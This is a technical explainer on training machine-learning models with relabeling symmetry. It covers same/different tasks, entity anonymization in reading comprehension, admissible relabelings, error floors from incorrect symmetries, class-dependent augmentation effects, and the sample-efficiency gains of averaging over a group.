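# Training with relabeling symmetry to make models learn structure instead of surface cues

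## What relabeling symmetry is and which surface cues it is meant to remove

A task has relabeling symmetry if its names are arbitrary, meaning that consistently replacing every name in a problem leaves the right answer the same or changes only the names in it. Machine-learning methods that train with relabeling symmetry use this property. Engineers either randomly reassign names during training or build the network so that renaming cannot change what it computes. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters (its weights) until its outputs match a finite set of examples. Many different rules can match those examples equally well, and these methods address that difficulty.

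### The same/different task

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) gives a letter version of the same-different task, which psychologists have long used with people and animals. In the training set, AA and BB are labeled "same", and AB and BA are labeled "different". A model could memorize the four strings with their answers, or it could compare the first letter with the second. Either method scores 100% on the training set, so testing the model on those four strings can't show which method it uses. Testing it on CC and CD can, because a model that compares letters gets both right, while a model that memorized the training set has no stored answer for either. C and D are held-out symbols, which the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only in tests.

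A surface cue is a feature of the input, such as a name or a texture, that predicts the answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. In the four-string set, only the whole string can be a surface cue, because A and B each occur equally often under both answers. Other training sets contain simpler cues. In a set of AA, BB, CD and DC, for example, the presence of an A predicts "same". A shortcut is a solution that relies on surface cues and fails when they stop matching the answer. Answering "same" whenever there is an A is a shortcut that fails on AC. A structural solution uses the relations between the parts of the input, not their identity.

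A relabeling replaces the symbols in an example with other symbols, consistently and one-to-one. For example, replacing A with C and B with D turns AA into CC and AB into CD. The replacement must be one-to-one so that different symbols stay different. If both A and B became C, the "different" pair AB would become the "same" pair CC.

The relabelings of a fixed alphabet form a group, meaning that applying one after another gives a relabeling, and every relabeling can be undone by a relabeling. A four-letter alphabet has 24 relabelings. An input's orbit is the set of all inputs that the group's transformations can turn it into. The sixteen two-letter strings over A, B, C and D fall into two orbits, the four doubles and the twelve mixed pairs, so whether a string's letters are the same or different depends only on its orbit. A model that treats every member of an orbit alike therefore has two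 answers to learn instead of sixteen, and what it learns about AA also applies to CC.

A model can respect a symmetry in two ways. Invariance means that relabeling the input leaves the output unchanged, as it should in the same/different task. In symbols, f(πx) = f(x), where x is the input, f(x) is the output and π is a relabeling. Equivariance means that the output is relabeled in the same way as the input, so f(πx) = πf(x). *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates equivariance with a recall task in which a sequence contains *a* followed by *b*, then *a* appears again, and the model must answer *b*. If *a* and *b* are renamed *u* and *v*, the answer must become *v*.

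Some relabelings change the task. For example, "Paris" is the right answer to a question about the capital of France, but swapping "France" and "Italy" in the question makes that answer wrong. A relabeling is admissible if the new right answer is the old one with the same relabeling applied to any symbols it contains.

### Marcus's challenge

Researchers doubted that networks find structural solutions unaided long before today's models. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained a small network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. The network mastered the task when trained on all 1,024 numbers. When it was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0, it also ended its copies of odd numbers in 0, so it copied 1111111111 as 1111111110. A second network, trained on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket".

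Marcus traced the failure to back-propagation, the standard procedure for correcting weights after an error. Back-propagation changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit where the connection starts. An input unit that stays at zero throughout training therefore keeps its initial, random weights. Each output unit also learns separately from the others, so learning to copy nine digits teaches the network nothing about copying the tenth. Marcus concluded that training on 999 words would not help with the thousandth.

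The same article concedes that the network's answer was a reasonable induction, since nothing in the even numbers indicates that the last digit can be 1. People do not draw that inference. The concession matters more here than the network's failure because it shows that the data did not determine the rule, so something else had to.

One candidate is how the inputs are represented. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) gave a more careful version of the argument, in which a network that represents each whole number with a single unit extends the copying rule without trouble. Another candidate is the architecture. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) repeated the copying task with five digits. After training on the same sixteen examples, an ordinary network got 12% of the odd numbers right, while a network that used one set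 of weights for every digit position got 100%. This symmetry moves digits between positions and does not rename anything, but it also let the network extend the rule to odd numbers.

The training regime matters as well. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, found that plain multilayer networks can judge sameness for new symbols after seeing few training symbols if training substantially reshapes their internal representations. Networks whose representations barely change need far more symbols. Boix-Adserà and colleagues, however, prove that plain multilayer networks fail on unseen symbols, while transformers, the architecture behind current language models, succeed given enough varied data. The results probably differ because of how the symbols are encoded. Tong and Pehlevan's symbols are random vectors spread across all the input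 units, so a new symbol never uses an untrained unit. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, organized training into short separate tasks, and image networks that had mostly stayed at chance then learned the relation from exactly the same images.

Marcus's conclusion about the thousandth word no longer holds for neural networks in general, but it is still a fair description of what happens when the encoding, the architecture and the training all lack the symmetry.

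### Random labels, fixed and redrawn

A model can answer from associations stored in its parameters, which is called in-weights learning, or from information in the current input without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, measured the two separately with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each test sequence shows eight labeled images and then a ninth image to classify. To test in-context learning, they took characters absent from training and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1, so the model could only get the answer from the eight examples. To test in-weights learning, they kept the training labels and left the queried character out of the eight examples, so the model had to rely on associations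 learned in training.

The phrase "training on random labels" covers two practices that act on these abilities in opposite ways.

In the older practice, the experimenter randomizes the labels once and then keeps them fixed. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) did this with CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. A network of about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random labels in the training set and 9.78% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, which has a million images and 1,000 categories, another network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. No rule connected the images to their labels, so a network could only memorize the pairs, and it could do that because each image kept the same label on every pass through the data.

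The result was hard for the theory of generalization to explain, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as evidence that these networks do not succeed on natural data because they can represent only a few functions. For relabeling, the result shows only that networks of ordinary size can memorize their training data, so a perfect training score is not evidence that a network has learned the structure. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on random labels learn more than the pairings of images and labels. Their parameters also align with the main directions of variation in the images, which can make this training a useful first stage for a later task.

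In the other practice, the labels are reassigned in every episode. An episode is one self-contained training sequence with its own examples and query, and labels keep the same meaning within it. If a coin toss decides in each episode which of two characters gets label 0 and which gets label 1, a model that looks only at the query image has a one-half chance of being right, or 1/k with k labels. Memorizing which label goes with which character doesn't improve those odds, because the pairing is redrawn in each episode. The model can instead find the answer by comparing the query image with the episode's examples and copying the label of the one that matches. The weights can still usefully store that procedure.

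Redrawing the labels at random on every pass helps only because those examples are there. Without them, the labels would be noise, and the model would have nothing to learn about the answer.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and redrawn labels on Omniglot in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. In the fixed condition, each character kept its label throughout training and also appeared among the examples, so the models could answer every query from either memory or context. Their in-context accuracy rose early, then gradually declined as their in-weights accuracy improved. In the other condition, the labels 0 and 1 were reassigned in every sequence. All four network designs tested came close to 100% accuracy by a million training steps, and differed mainly in how quickly they reached it. Chan and colleagues had earlier found that in-context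 learning was stronger when each character could take more labels.

These are small tasks with clean examples, and the experimenters had already removed some shortcuts by hand. In many of Chan and colleagues' training sequences, the queried character appears three times among the eight examples. A model could have succeeded by naming the most common label, so they made a second character appear three times as well. Redrawing the labels would not have removed that cue, because the most common label stays the most common whatever it is renamed.

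### Anonymized names in news stories

The same weakness shows up at full scale in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015), the best-known early use of randomly reassigned names on natural text. The goal was to train models to answer questions about a news article from the article itself. Hermann and colleagues took about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, which both print bullet-point summaries with their stories, and turned each summary point into a question by blanking out one named entity, such as a person or place. The wording around the blank can be a surface cue. In a headline about beating breast X or fighting prostate X, a model trained on Daily Mail text will fill in "cancer" without using the article.

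To fix this, Hermann and colleagues first used software to work out which expressions in a story referred to the same entity. They then replaced each entity with an abstract marker, so that a television host became "ent212" throughout the story and the question. Finally, they shuffled the markers at random each time a model was given the story. Remembering something about "ent212" no longer helped the model, and they concluded that its only remaining strategy was to use the accompanying story.

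Articles also contain surface cues other than names. Choosing the marker that occurs most often gave the right answer for 33.2% of the CNN test questions, in articles with about 25 candidates on average. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) built a conventional classifier from a handful of hand-written features, including how often a candidate occurs, where it first appears, and whether the words next to it match the words next to the blank. It reached 67.9% on CNN, compared with 63.8% for the best neural network in the original paper. Removing the matching of neighboring words lowered accuracy most, followed by removing frequency. Shuffling the markers changes none of these features, so a model can ignore names completely and still answer many questions with little reading.

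Anonymizing also caused problems. The software sometimes gave one person two markers, for example by treating "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" as different people. The replacement was then no longer one-to-one, and a model could pick the right person and still be marked wrong. Anonymizing also removed knowledge that readers legitimately get from names, and Chen and colleagues found questions that even a human could not answer without it. They thought systems were unlikely ever to get the last 20% of questions right, and they attributed most of those questions to such faults in how the data was prepared.

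For the method to produce a structural solution, the relabelings must be admissible, and each example must contain enough information to determine what the new names refer to. Cues that remain after the renaming must not be enough to answer by themselves. The network and its training must also be capable of finding the relational rule once memorized names no longer help. Marcus's copying network, for example, did not meet this condition.

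## Deciding which relabelings leave the right answer unchanged

Before randomizing names, an engineer has to decide which symbols are arbitrary and which carry meaning the task needs. Arbitrary symbols that keep their names can still act as surface cues, while renaming meaningful ones makes some right answers wrong, which further training can't repair.

### Interchangeable and fixed tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) divides a vocabulary into interchangeable tokens, which can be swapped with one another without changing the meaning, and fixed tokens, which cannot. An admissible relabeling permutes only the interchangeable tokens.

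In logic, the interchangeable tokens are the letters that stand for statements. The formula "p and not q" holds when p is true and q is false. Swapping p and q throughout the formula also swaps them in the solution. The words "and" and "not" are fixed, because replacing "and" with "or" gives a formula with different solutions. In programming, λx.x+1 and λy.y+1 are the same function, because x and y are bound variables, names that a function introduces for its own use. The plus sign, the number 1 and the names of library functions are fixed.

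Işık and Li call this sorting straightforward in such domains. That is true for running or checking a program, since the grammar determines which names are bound. But a variable name like "total_price" also helps a reader work out what the program is for, so a model that writes documentation needs it. Models also rely on names when the task doesn't require them. Işık and Li cite work by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska in which edits that preserve a program's behavior cut language models' performance on coding tasks by up to 70%. Renaming variables was only one of those edits, so its effect may be smaller.

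Ordinary text has no grammar that marks which names are arbitrary. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) note that changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not affect a model that judges whether a review is positive. The same change should affect a model that recommends restaurants by cuisine, so whether a word is interchangeable depends on the task. Hermann and colleagues treated every entity in their news stories as interchangeable, and some of their questions became unanswerable even for people.

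### Relabelings that preserve a relation

Sorting tokens into two lists is too coarse when the answer depends on how tokens are connected. Musat and colleagues, who study how transformers train on such tasks, define admissible relabelings by the connections that they preserve. Let V be the vocabulary and S_V the set of all its permutations. Let R be the relation that the task relies on, written as a set of token groups, such as all pairs of associated words. The admissible relabelings are then

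Aut(V, R) = {π ∈ S_V : w ∈ R ⇔ π(w) ∈ R}.

This set is called the automorphism group of R. The double arrow means that associated tokens must stay associated and unassociated tokens must stay unassociated.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens, a, b, c and d, in which a goes with b and c goes with d, so that R = {{a, b}, {c, d}}. An admissible relabeling can send a to any of the four tokens. It must then send b to that token's partner. Two tokens remain for c, and d takes the last one. This gives 4 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 8 admissible relabelings out of 24:

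- Four keep each pair in place: changing nothing, swapping a with b, swapping c with d, and making both swaps.
- Two exchange the pairs directly: a with c and b with d, or a with d and b with c.
- Two move the tokens around a cycle: a→c→b→d→a, or a→d→b→c→a.

Swapping only b and c is inadmissible, because it turns the pair {a, b} into {a, c}, which is not in R.

Any token in this vocabulary can be relabeled, but two-thirds of the relabelings break the task. The admissible share falls quickly as the vocabulary grows. With k pairs, 2^k × k! of the (2k)! permutations are admissible, so for ten tokens in five pairs the share is one in 945. Randomly shuffling a whole vocabulary of that size would almost always destroy the associations.

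The group also depends on the kind of relation R is. If the pairs are ordered, as in France–Paris and Italy–Rome, a relabeling cannot turn a country into a city, so only two of the 24 remain. One changes nothing, and the other swaps France with Italy and Paris with Rome. If the associations instead change from one sequence to the next, so that the model has to read them from the context, there is no fixed relation to preserve and all 24 are allowed. In some of the vocabularies that Musat and colleagues study, only the common tokens have partners, so the rare tokens can be permuted freely among themselves.

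An engineer can't determine from the definition whether R is complete. If R leaves out a relation that the task depends on, the group will be too large. Learning the symmetry from data is sometimes possible, but usually somebody has to write R down from knowledge of the task.

### What a wrong symmetry costs

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways a symmetry can relate to the data. Suppose x is an input in the data, g is a transformation, and f(x) is the right answer for x. The symmetry is correct at x if gx also occurs in the data and its right answer is the transformed answer, f(gx) = g f(x). It is incorrect if gx occurs but has a different right answer, and extrinsic if gx never occurs.

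The same transformation can be a correct, incorrect, or extrinsic symmetry for different inputs in one dataset. In digit classification, a half-turn leaves a 0 as a 0, so the symmetry is correct for that input. It turns a 6 into a 9, so it is incorrect there. It turns a 4 into a shape that is not a digit, so it is extrinsic there.

Imposing an incorrect symmetry on a model sets a minimum error rate. Suppose that 70% of an orbit's probability belongs to inputs whose right answer is A, and 30% to inputs whose right answer is B. An invariant classifier must give every input in the orbit the same answer. Its best choice is A, which is wrong 30% of the time.

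Adding up the orbits gives the floor for the whole dataset:

error ≥ Σ_O [P(O) − max_y P(O, y)].

Here P(O) is the probability that an input falls in orbit O, and P(O, y) is the probability that it falls in O and has y as its right answer. If the 70/30 orbit holds half of the data, it adds 15 percentage points to the floor. A larger network or more data can't lower the floor, because the derivation uses only the classifier's invariance. For numerical answers and squared error, the floor is the variance of the right answers within each orbit, averaged over the orbits.

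Wang and colleagues tested the bound on printed digits with a network that is invariant to the eight rotations and reflections of a square. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees gives a 9, so the network cannot tell the two apart. They make up about a fifth of the data, and the network should get half of them wrong, which gives an error floor of 10%. The measured error was 7.5%, which Wang and colleagues think is below the floor because a rotated 9 is not exactly a 6 in some fonts. An ordinary convolutional network, a standard image model without this built-in symmetry, had an error of 3.4%. With the symmetry built in, accuracy on 6 fell from 94.93% to 63.08%, while accuracy on 8, which has the symmetry, rose from 93.65% to 95.88%.

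With handwritten digits, accuracy fell most on the digit 2, from 98.62% to 91.84%, because a flipped 2 can look like a 5. Someone who checked only the rotations for conflicts would have missed this one.

Extrinsic symmetry creates no conflicting answers, so it doesn't raise the error floor. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which gave the original definitions, suggested that it may help learning. Wang and colleagues then built cases where it hurts. In one, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of its workspace had different shades of gray, so the data never contained a scene's mirror image. A network with built-in mirror symmetry succeeded only 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. The symmetric network had to learn the pattern of grays to tell left from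 right, which the ordinary network could do directly.

Replacing names with markers such as "ent212" is extrinsic in this sense, because newspapers don't print such markers. A zero error floor therefore does not guarantee that anonymizing names is harmless.

### Average gains and class-level losses

Some image augmentations preserve the correct label for most of a dataset but not all of it. Random cropping, the best-studied case, trains a network on randomly chosen parts of each photograph, enlarged to full size and given the original label. Crops do not form a group, since cropping cannot be undone, but the engineer still has to check whether the original label is correct for the crop.

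Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained a ResNet-50 image network on ImageNet with different cropping strengths, averaging results over 20 trained networks per setting. The mildest setting used whole images, while the strongest could keep as little as 8% of an image. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, had earlier compared methods using five runs of each and found that random cropping hurt 12.3% of the classes on average.

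Balestriero and colleagues explain the losses by showing that the same crop can preserve the right label for one class but not for another. Networks could recognize some classes from 8% of the image, while for others the information needed to identify the class started to disappear when the crop kept around 50%. They also prove that if a transformation changes the right answer but the training label stays the same, a network that fits the augmented data perfectly has learned the wrong function.

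A wrong symmetry only partly explains the harm to some classes. Weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small without transforming the images, also affected classes unequally. The harm from cropping varied with the architecture. In a statistical test, cropping failed to improve 4.5% of classes for ResNet-50, but only 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for a newer convolutional network.

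Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that faulty labels had made the accuracy losses look larger than they were. ImageNet gives each picture one label even when several are right, and it has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When the researchers accepted any correct label, the average loss on the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5% to 1%. Accuracy on "barn spider" was now highest with the strongest cropping.

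Some of the remaining confusions were real mistakes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, but the network still trains on it as a "car", so it then answers "car" for pictures from the separate class "wheel". Balestriero and colleagues had turned off random cropping for the classes that it harmed, such as "wheel", but this failed because the crops of cars cause the confusion. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the cropping for 50 classes that the network had begun to predict too often.

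| Cropping policy | Accuracy on all classes | On the 50 harmed classes | On the other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| None for harmed classes (Balestriero and colleagues) | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Adjusted for over-predicted classes (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

The adjusted policy gave the harmed classes about half the gain that mild cropping would have, and it barely lowered the average. But finding out which classes to adjust requires first training networks at several cropping strengths.

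*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) later looked for the same effect in methods that blend two training images into one. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that narrowed the accuracy gaps between classes on five datasets.

An augmentation can also strengthen a surface cue. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that random cropping made networks rely more on texture and less on shape, while augmentations that change an image's appearance did the reverse. This may be because a small crop often loses an object's outline but keeps its texture. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) derive a more general trade-off based on how far the transformations can move an input. Small movements do little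 to prevent memorization, but large ones make the training data less like the data the model will be used on.

### Augmentation as an imitated intervention

Causal analysis gives a more exact account of when a transformation is safe. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, use photographs of cows in pastures and camels in deserts. The country where a picture is taken influences both the animal and the landscape, so the landscape predicts the animal without causing it to be a cow or a camel. The landscape is a nuisance variable, one that affects the input but should not affect the answer. Photographing a cow after moving it to a desert would break the link between landscape and animal. Such a move is an intervention, an outside change to one variable while the others stay the same. Randomly changing the colors in existing photographs is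 an easier way to approximate this intervention.

The imitation works under a condition that Ilse and colleagues write as

aug(F(h_d, h_y)) = F(do(h_d), h_y).

A process F produces an image from features of the animal, h_y, and features of its surroundings, h_d. Editing the finished image must give the same result as changing the surroundings, written do(h_d), and taking the picture again. Similarly, changing the names in a text must give the text somebody would have written if the people had been called something else. Renaming "Mary" to "John" fails this test if the next sentence still calls John "she".

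Ilse and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits at four angles, training on three and testing on the fourth. Random rotation raised average accuracy from 85.7% to 95.9%. Wang and colleagues measured losses on handwritten digits, but their test digits came from the same distribution as the training digits, so orientation was still useful information. The value of a symmetry therefore depends partly on whether the nuisance variable will change when the model is in use.

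Adding more transformations can make models less accurate. When Ilse and colleagues applied all ten of their candidate augmentations together, accuracy on the rotated digits fell to 70.5%, well below the result without augmentation. On a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it was 58.8%, compared with 74.9% for color changes alone and 67.1% for no augmentation. Random rotation alone also lowered accuracy on these images. Rotating a picture of a dog doesn't change the correct label, but models benefit from the fact that dogs in pictures are usually upright.

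To choose among augmentations, Ilse and colleagues train a second classifier to recognize the surroundings or the style of picture, and keep the augmentation that lowers its accuracy most. This doesn't test whether the augmentation preserves the animal, since turning every image black would also lower the classifier's accuracy. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that in real applications there is usually no way to confirm that an augmentation changes all the nuisance features and none of the features that the label determines.

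An incomplete set of transformations can leave the wrong feature as the easiest one to learn. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) studied networks that learn without labels by giving similar internal representations to two altered versions of an image. They call whatever the alterations leave unchanged "content" and whatever they may change "style". They prove that such training can recover all of the content and none of the style. The proof assumes that the alterations never change content, that every style variable has some chance of changing, that the image determines all the underlying variables, and that data is unlimited. It allows style to depend on content, but not content to depend on style.

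Their experiments with computer-generated objects show that "content" in this sense is not always what the engineer wants. When they used only small crops, the learned representation predicted the background color perfectly but the type of object no better than chance, because all the crops shared the background color. When they also distorted the colors, the representation predicted the type of object perfectly.

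A program can easily replace a name, but sometimes it can't produce the altered copies, as when a review must be rewritten with the opposite sentiment and everything else unchanged. Veitch and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training that makes predictions statistically independent of the nuisance variable. The right penalty depends on what causes what. Star ratings reflect an opinion that also shapes the review, so the predicted rating should be independent of the film's genre among reviews with the same actual rating. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it. If some outside factor, such as the type of product, links sentiment to helpfulness, the predicted helpfulness should be independent of sentiment across all reviews. The wrong penalty may fail to remove the dependence or may discard useful information. Even the right form of independence is necessary but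 not sufficient, so a model can satisfy it and still change its answer when the nuisance variable changes.

### Questions to ask before randomizing

- Can a person still answer after the renaming? Giving people a sample of renamed examples is a cheap way to find out whether the names carried information that the task needs.
- Which relations between the symbols does the answer use? Alphabetical order, numerical size and grammatical gender are easy to overlook. Each one belongs in R, and the relabelings must preserve it.
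- Do examples with different answers become identical? Renaming the symbols in each example, and in its answer, by order of first appearance gives all full relabelings of an example the same form. The share of minority answers within each form then estimates the error floor. In long texts two examples will rarely coincide, so finding no conflicts there is weak evidence that the symmetry is correct.
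- Does the renaming suit every kind of example? Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class, counting both the cases that each model misses and the cases that it wrongly assigns to a class.
- Will the names be just as arbitrary where the model is used? If they will go on predicting the answer there, removing them may cost accuracy.
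- What else does the nuisance variable affect? Replacing an actor's name in a film review leaves the plot summary, which may reveal the genre just as well.

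## How averaging over a symmetry reduces what must be learned

The gain from training with admissible relabelings depends on how much of a model's error comes from treating members of the same orbit differently. Averaging over the group isolates that part of the error, which can be calculated exactly in simple models.

### The averaging operator

Let G be a finite group with |G| members, and let f be any function that gives each input x a number. The averaging operator Q replaces f(x) with the mean of f over all the transformed versions of x:

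Qf(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(gx).

The average Qf is invariant, because transforming x first only changes the order of the terms in the sum. Any function can therefore be written as f = Qf + (f − Qf), an invariant part plus a remainder. The remainder averages to zero over every orbit, since averaging a second time changes nothing. If the answer contains names, f(gx) uses the new names, so each term must be translated back to the original names before averaging.

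Suppose that, in the same/different task with the letters A to D, a model gives each string a score, where 1 means "same" and 0 means "different". The model has seen AA and BB often but CC and DD rarely.

| String | Score f | Average Qf | Remainder f − Qf |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| BB | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| CC | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| DD | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The right score is 1 every time. The mean squared error is 0.285 before averaging and 0.16 after. The difference, 0.125, equals the mean square of the remainders.

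Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove that this always happens under three conditions. The target f* must be invariant, the noise in the answers Y must have zero mean and be independent of the input X, and all members of an orbit must be equally likely to occur. Then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − Qf(X))²] + E[(f(X) − Qf(X))²],

where E stands for the expected value. To see why, write the model's error as f* − Qf minus the remainder, and expand the square. The cross term multiplies f* − Qf, which is constant on each orbit, by the remainder, which averages to zero there, so it vanishes. The remainder is therefore pure error, however the model was trained.

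Averaging can increase the error when the condition on the inputs fails. If the test contained only AA and BB, averaging would raise the error in the table from 0.005 to 0.16, because it would mix good scores with bad ones for strings that never appear in the test.

The result also supports test-time augmentation, a common trick in which an engineer averages a finished model's outputs over random transformations of each input. Averaging guarantees lower squared error but not higher accuracy. Suppose the correct answer for all four doubles is "same", their scores are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and any score above 0.5 counts as "same". Three of the four answers are right. Averaging gives all four a score of 0.45, which makes them all wrong even though the squared error has gone down.

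### A regression with ten inputs

Linear regression shows how large the gain can be. In this example, the ten inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the target is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance 1. If permuting the inputs never changes the weighted sum, the ten true weights must all be equal. Ordinary least squares without a constant term still estimates ten separate weights, here from 50 examples.

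The excess error is the expected squared error on new inputs beyond the unavoidable noise. Because the inputs are independent and have variance 1, it equals the sum of the squared errors in the ten weights.

Least squares estimates each input's weight from the part of that input left over after regressing it on the other nine in the sample. If R is the sum of squares of that leftover part and the noise has variance 1, the estimated weight has variance 1/R. Regressing on nine inputs uses nine of the sample's 50 degrees of freedom, so R follows a chi-squared distribution with 41 degrees of freedom. The mean of 1/R for k degrees of freedom is 1/(k − 2), which here is 1/39. Summed over the ten weights, the expected excess error is 10/39, or about 0.26.

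Averaging the fitted function over all permutations of its inputs gives every input the mean of the ten fitted weights, because each weight is applied to each input equally often. The ten weight errors then all equal the mean error ē, so the excess error is 10ē². Errors in different weights are uncorrelated overall, because flipping the sign of one input gives an equally likely sample with the opposite correlation. The expected value of ē² is therefore one-tenth of 1/39, and the expected excess error is 1/39, or about 0.026.

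The difference between the two results is 9/39. It agrees with the general formula that Elesedy and Zaidi derive for n examples and d inputs when n > d + 1:

reduction in error = σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1).

Here σ² is the noise variance, and dim A is the number of independent directions in which the weights can vary while the averaged function stays at zero. The value of dim A is nine for permutations of ten inputs. It is one for a symmetry that only reverses the sign of one input, so averaging would remove just 1/39 in that case.

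The gain from averaging shrinks as data accumulates. With 500 examples, averaging reduces the excess error from about 0.020 to 0.002, which is small compared with the noise of 1. The gain can be substantial when there are fewer examples than weights, as is common with neural networks. With five noiseless examples and the smallest weights that fit them, averaging reduces the expected error from 50% of the target's variance to about 29%.

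Using the symmetry before fitting gives a slightly lower expected error than averaging afterward. A model with one shared weight has an expected excess error of 1/48, or about 0.021. Least squares on a dataset containing every permutation of every example gives exactly the same model, because the ten inputs are then interchangeable in the data.

Averaging over all 3,628,800 permutations of ten inputs reduced the excess error only tenfold, because the symmetry reduced the number of weights to estimate from ten to one. Averaging over just the ten cyclic shifts, which move every input along by the same number of places, would have had the same effect.

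### Augmentation as approximate averaging

Exact averaging over a large group is impractical for most networks, but augmentation approximates it during training. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) analyze the usual procedure in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, applies a random transformation to each, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error. On average, this step is the same as a step on the augmented loss, which averages each example's loss over all its transformed versions. Hermann and colleagues did this with a group of renamings when they reshuffled the entity markers each time a news story came up in training.

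Averaging helps by reducing variance. If the distribution of inputs is invariant, the variance of any quantity f splits into a part between orbits and a part within them:

Var f(X) = Var Qf(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)].

Averaging keeps the mean and removes the last term. If f is the gradient, the direction and size of the weight change computed from one example, the last term measures how much that change depends on the names that happen to appear in the example. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same split to the estimate of the loss.

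Averaging over only k transformations also leaves the mean unchanged, and it removes variance in proportion to how much the k results differ. Chen and colleagues therefore advise choosing transformations whose effects vary a lot, so relabeling symbols that don't appear in an example is wasted effort.

In one simulation, the task was to estimate the mean of 100 normally distributed coordinates whose joint distribution stayed the same when their order was reversed. Adding reversed copies of the data halved the squared error. In a simplified two-layer network whose inputs could be shifted in a circle, augmentation improved efficiency by a factor of about half the number of inputs. That calculation assumes far more data than parameters, so it doesn't describe the large networks where engineers mostly use augmentation.

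If the transformed inputs are only roughly as likely as the originals, augmentation lowers variance but adds some bias, and it can do more harm than good. Bouyahia and colleagues also measured memorization, as the amount of information the trained weights held about the training data. In their experiments with images of digits and clothing, small rotations and shifts reduced this amount.

### How much data a symmetry saves

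Theorists have the most exact results for kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The similarity measure can be made invariant by averaging it over the group. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, prove that with a finite group, n examples are then worth n × |G| examples without the symmetry. Up to a constant, the excess error is at most

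(σ² V / (n |G|))^(s/(s + d/2)),

where V is the volume of the input space, d is its dimension and s measures how smooth the target is. They also prove that no method can beat this rate on the hardest targets by more than a constant factor. For a task on sets of m elements, where order is irrelevant, |G| is m!, so a set of five makes each example worth 120. The error falls by less than that. If s equals d, the exponent is 2/3 and the bound falls by a factor of about 24.

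For example, any reasonable function on a circle is a sum of sine and cosine waves, and learning it means estimating the size of each wave. If the function is known to be the same on the left half as on the right, about half the waves have size zero and don't need to be estimated. In general, a symmetry group of size |G| leaves about one in |G| of the high-frequency components to estimate.

The "high-frequency" condition matters for large groups. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, show that the saving reaches the full group size only when there is enough data, and can be much smaller before that. Polynomials in ten inputs show why. Linear functions have ten coefficients, which permutation symmetry reduces to one. Quadratic terms have 55, which it reduces to two, one for the squares and one for the products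 of different inputs. The ratio approaches one in 3,628,800 only for polynomials of high degree, and estimating those takes a lot of data. Even with a symmetry of this kind, the data needed still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d, if all that is known about the target is that it doesn't change abruptly.

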